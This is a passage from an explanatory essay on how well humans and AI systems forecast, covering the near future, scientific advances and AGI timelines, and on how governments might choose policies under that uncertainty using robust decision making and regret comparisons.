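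Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Its main objection is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but this objection is correct and the institute accepts it. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal work.

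Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. On some questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current price in a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome, and an older model's forecasts matched those prices almost perfectly. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 entrants in August 2026 and found that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price, so copying the market was about as good as anything people could do on these questions.

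Metaculus runs a fairer contest, because it recruits ten of its best forecasters each time. Its main score is zero when the AI team and the humans are equally accurate and negative when the humans are ahead. The AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best humans, having written a year earlier that they could not compete with them.

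All of this concerns the near future. The spring questions closed between January and May 2026, and a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. It read more than 200 sources in five minutes and answered 7%, at a cost of $8. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since all three could have read the same articles and failed to anticipate the same future invention.

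The 7% also depends on a forecast about AI. According to the system's explanation, halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance of halving colds is 5% without that acceleration and 40% with it. Someone who gives the acceleration a 10% chance should answer 8.5%, and someone who gives it 50% should answer 22.5%. A forecaster who is wrong about AI may therefore be wrong about medicine, energy and employment too.

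A fair test of ten-year forecasts will probably have to take ten years, because researchers cannot easily speed it up by asking today's models about the past. A model trained in 2026 has already learned what happened between 2010 and 2020, and it cannot reliably ignore that knowledge. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models that were only told to pretend not to know the outcomes differed by 52% from those of models that did not know them.

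### Forecasting scientific advances

One test is closer to forecasting inventions, though it covers only about two years. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether a given advance would happen, which of four methods would achieve it, and when. The table covers results that appeared after each model's training data ended.

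| Model | Correct on whether | Correct on method | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 25.6 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 45% | 43% | 4.9 months late |

Random guessing would score 50% on whether an advance would happen and 25% on the method. The models were therefore good at recognising a promising method on a list, but no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. When the models had to propose a method, the best average mark was about 5 out of 10, and their proposals usually differed from what the scientists had done. This resembles the problem of unconceived alternatives, because it is much easier to pick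 the right idea from a list than to think of it.

The yes-or-no results are less informative than they look. GPT-5.4 scored 49% on events after its training data ended and 50% on earlier events, whose outcomes it could have read about. Since it did no better on the past, something other than poor foresight is limiting its score. Many of the false statements were small alterations of true ones, so the test may partly measure how well a model notices details.

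The late dates are also partly due to how Wu and colleagues selected the advances. They included only those that had happened by March 2026, which makes even well-calibrated forecasters look slow. For example, GPT-5.4 expected a finding about opioid drugs in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. The same selection effect occurs with long-range forecasts of AI. Companies have also released stronger models since, so the results do not show a permanent limit.

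### Statements that survive the criticism

The safest claim a forecaster can make about a future technology is that it is possible. The human brain is a physical object that does research on about 20 watts, so a physical system can do research on that much power. This rules out plans that rely on AGI being impossible. Newcomb came close to making that kind of mistake about flight. The brain's example does not show whether anyone will succeed in building AGI, or when, or by what method.

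Forecasters can also say what cannot continue, such as the growth in spending on training runs or in the electricity they use. Suppose the largest AI training run uses 500 megawatts and that figure doubles every year. After 13 years, the largest run would use about 4.1 million megawatts, more than all the world's power stations now produce on average. Growth at that rate has to slow within about 13 years unless people build power stations at an unheard-of speed. Such limits apply to resources rather than to what AI can do with them, since better algorithms may achieve more with the same electricity.

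Short-range forecasts are useful if people revise them often. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that by next June an AI system will complete month-long software projects without help, and update that estimate every month. How useful these forecasts are depends on how long it takes to respond. If a government needs three years to set up an inspectorate but can trust forecasts only one year ahead, it has to start two years before it can get a reliable warning.

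Conditional forecasts avoid some of the uncertainty by assuming a condition instead of predicting whether it will hold. For example, a forecaster might say what AI will be able to do in 2030 if companies keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. The danger is that readers forget the condition.

A conditional forecast does not show what causes what. Suppose forecasters correctly say that AGI is likely to arrive sooner if governments restrict AI chips than if they do not. Because governments are most likely to impose restrictions when AGI already looks close, the forecast could be correct even if restrictions do not speed up AI. An official who wants to know what a restriction would achieve needs forecasters to compare worlds that are alike except for the restriction.

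AI systems may eventually help here, because they can work through far more combinations of conditions than a person can. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing the systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Unlike with real history, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

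Finally, forecasters can give a wide range of dates and state their assumptions. For example, someone could give AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, provided that no war or treaty stops the production of advanced chips. The range should be wide enough to allow for ideas and obstacles nobody has thought of. Even a range this wide is informative, because it implies a 40% chance of AGI between 2030 and 2045. Stating the assumptions also lets readers who think a treaty is likely see which one to change.

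### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe to make policy. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is solid evidence. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and give the example that governments do not spend much on preparing for alien invasions.

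Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count how many similar drivers had accidents. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Someone with neither past cases nor a reliable theory can only offer a judgement. They argue that estimates of AI catastrophe are all judgements, and that writing one as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement. They call this "pseudo-quantification" in their subtitle.

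A judgement can still deserve trust if the person making it has a good record, as the nuclear experts did. But nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. The participants' accuracy on short-range questions did not show which group to believe.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can check over time who is consistently right about AI. The reply also recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. Accountability is a good reason to collect probabilities about next year's AI, but a much weaker reason to collect them about extinction, because nobody would be left to hold forecasters accountable for failing to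 expect it.

Other defenders of probabilities make the stronger argument that a decision implies a probability even when the people making it refuse to state one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. A government that rejects it because of the cost is acting as though the chance of the loss were below 0.1%. If officials stated that figure, other people could challenge it.

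This argument is sound, but a decision shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold, and doesn't make that probability reliable. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% would both justify this precaution. If it cost $10 billion, only the specialists' 3% would justify it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning would then apply fully, because nobody knows which group is right.

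Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They oppose drastic restrictions that make sense only if the risk is high.

### No fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea that there is no need to prepare for AGI until experts agree it is close. Some people draw that conclusion from the failure of forecasts.

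Yudkowsky began with an experiment from 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that a fire alarm both tells people about a fire and lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought that AGI would have no such alarm, and that many experts would go on calling it distant until just before it arrived.

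Yudkowsky pointed out that even inventors can be badly wrong about how close they are to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Yudkowsky argued that a problem can feel fifty years away both when it is and when it is nearly solved, because in either case the person cannot yet see how to solve it.

He also described a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said a robot would not put away dishes without breaking them. Another said AI would not reach 80% or 90% on a common-sense test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. AI passed 90% on that test in 2019, about when the two years ran out. The researchers had been much more comfortable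 talking about decades than making predictions about the next two years that could soon be checked.

Yudkowsky was partly wrong about the alarm. After ChatGPT came out, surveyed researchers gave much earlier dates for human-level AI, and governments began to pay attention. But experts still have not reached a consensus, and their dates for AGI differ by decades.

Not knowing when AGI will arrive is also a bad reason to assume it will arrive late. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive between 2055 and 2065, and so gives it no chance of arriving before 2035. If they then admit that they know much less, and spread their probability evenly between 2027 and 2093, the middle of the range is still 2060, but the chance of AGI before 2035 rises to 8 years out of 66, or 12%. The chance of AGI after 2085 rises by the same amount, so ignorance is no reason to assume an early date either.

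### Choosing without knowing the date

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy when nobody can agree on how likely different futures are. Planners look for a policy that does acceptably in many futures, rather than the best one for the most likely future. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method in the early 2000s, and it has been used to study water supplies on the Colorado River, where future rainfall and population are both uncertain.

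Analysts first list the possible policies and the things they are unsure about. They use a computer model to simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of different futures. Next they look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to protect against them, and run the model again.

A very small version for AGI might compare two policies across two futures. The numbers are invented and show the total cost to society, including any damage, so lower is better.

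| Policy | AGI comes early | AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until AGI looks close | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Prepare now | 30 | 15 | 10 |

A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the better policy would have cost in the same future. If AGI comes early, waiting costs a government 100 and preparing now costs 30, so the regret from waiting is 70. If AGI comes late, some of the early work is wasted, and preparing now costs 15 compared with 5 for waiting, a regret of 10. Waiting is better if AGI comes late, but preparing now is the more robust choice because its largest regret is smaller.

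The same table shows that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the date. If p is the chance of early AGI, the average loss is 100p + 5(1 − p) from waiting and 30p + 15(1 − p) from preparing. The two are equal when p is 12.5%, and preparing is better when p is higher. Someone who gives early AGI a 20% chance and someone who gives it 70% can therefore both support preparing.

They might disagree about a more drastic policy, such as halting AI development now. Suppose halting would do 10 units of harm if AGI would otherwise have come early, and 80 if it would have come late, because people would go without useful AI for decades. Halting then does less harm on average than preparing only if the chance of early AGI is above about 76%. The decision to halt therefore depends heavily on when AGI would arrive, and forecasters cannot predict that confidently enough to settle it.

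The method still depends on judgement. Analysts have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a rough way of assigning probabilities, and they cannot include one that nobody has imagined. They may also be wrong about what a policy would achieve. If today's preparations proved useless against the kind of AI that arrived, preparing now might cost 110 in the early future instead of 30, and waiting would then be cheaper in both columns.

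For this reason, a careful analyst varies assumptions about both the date of AGI and how well the preparations work. Some preparations depend less than others on what AGI turns out to be like. Officials who understand AI and a law that lets a government act within weeks could be useful for many kinds of system, while detailed safety rules for today's chatbots might be no use for a system that works differently.
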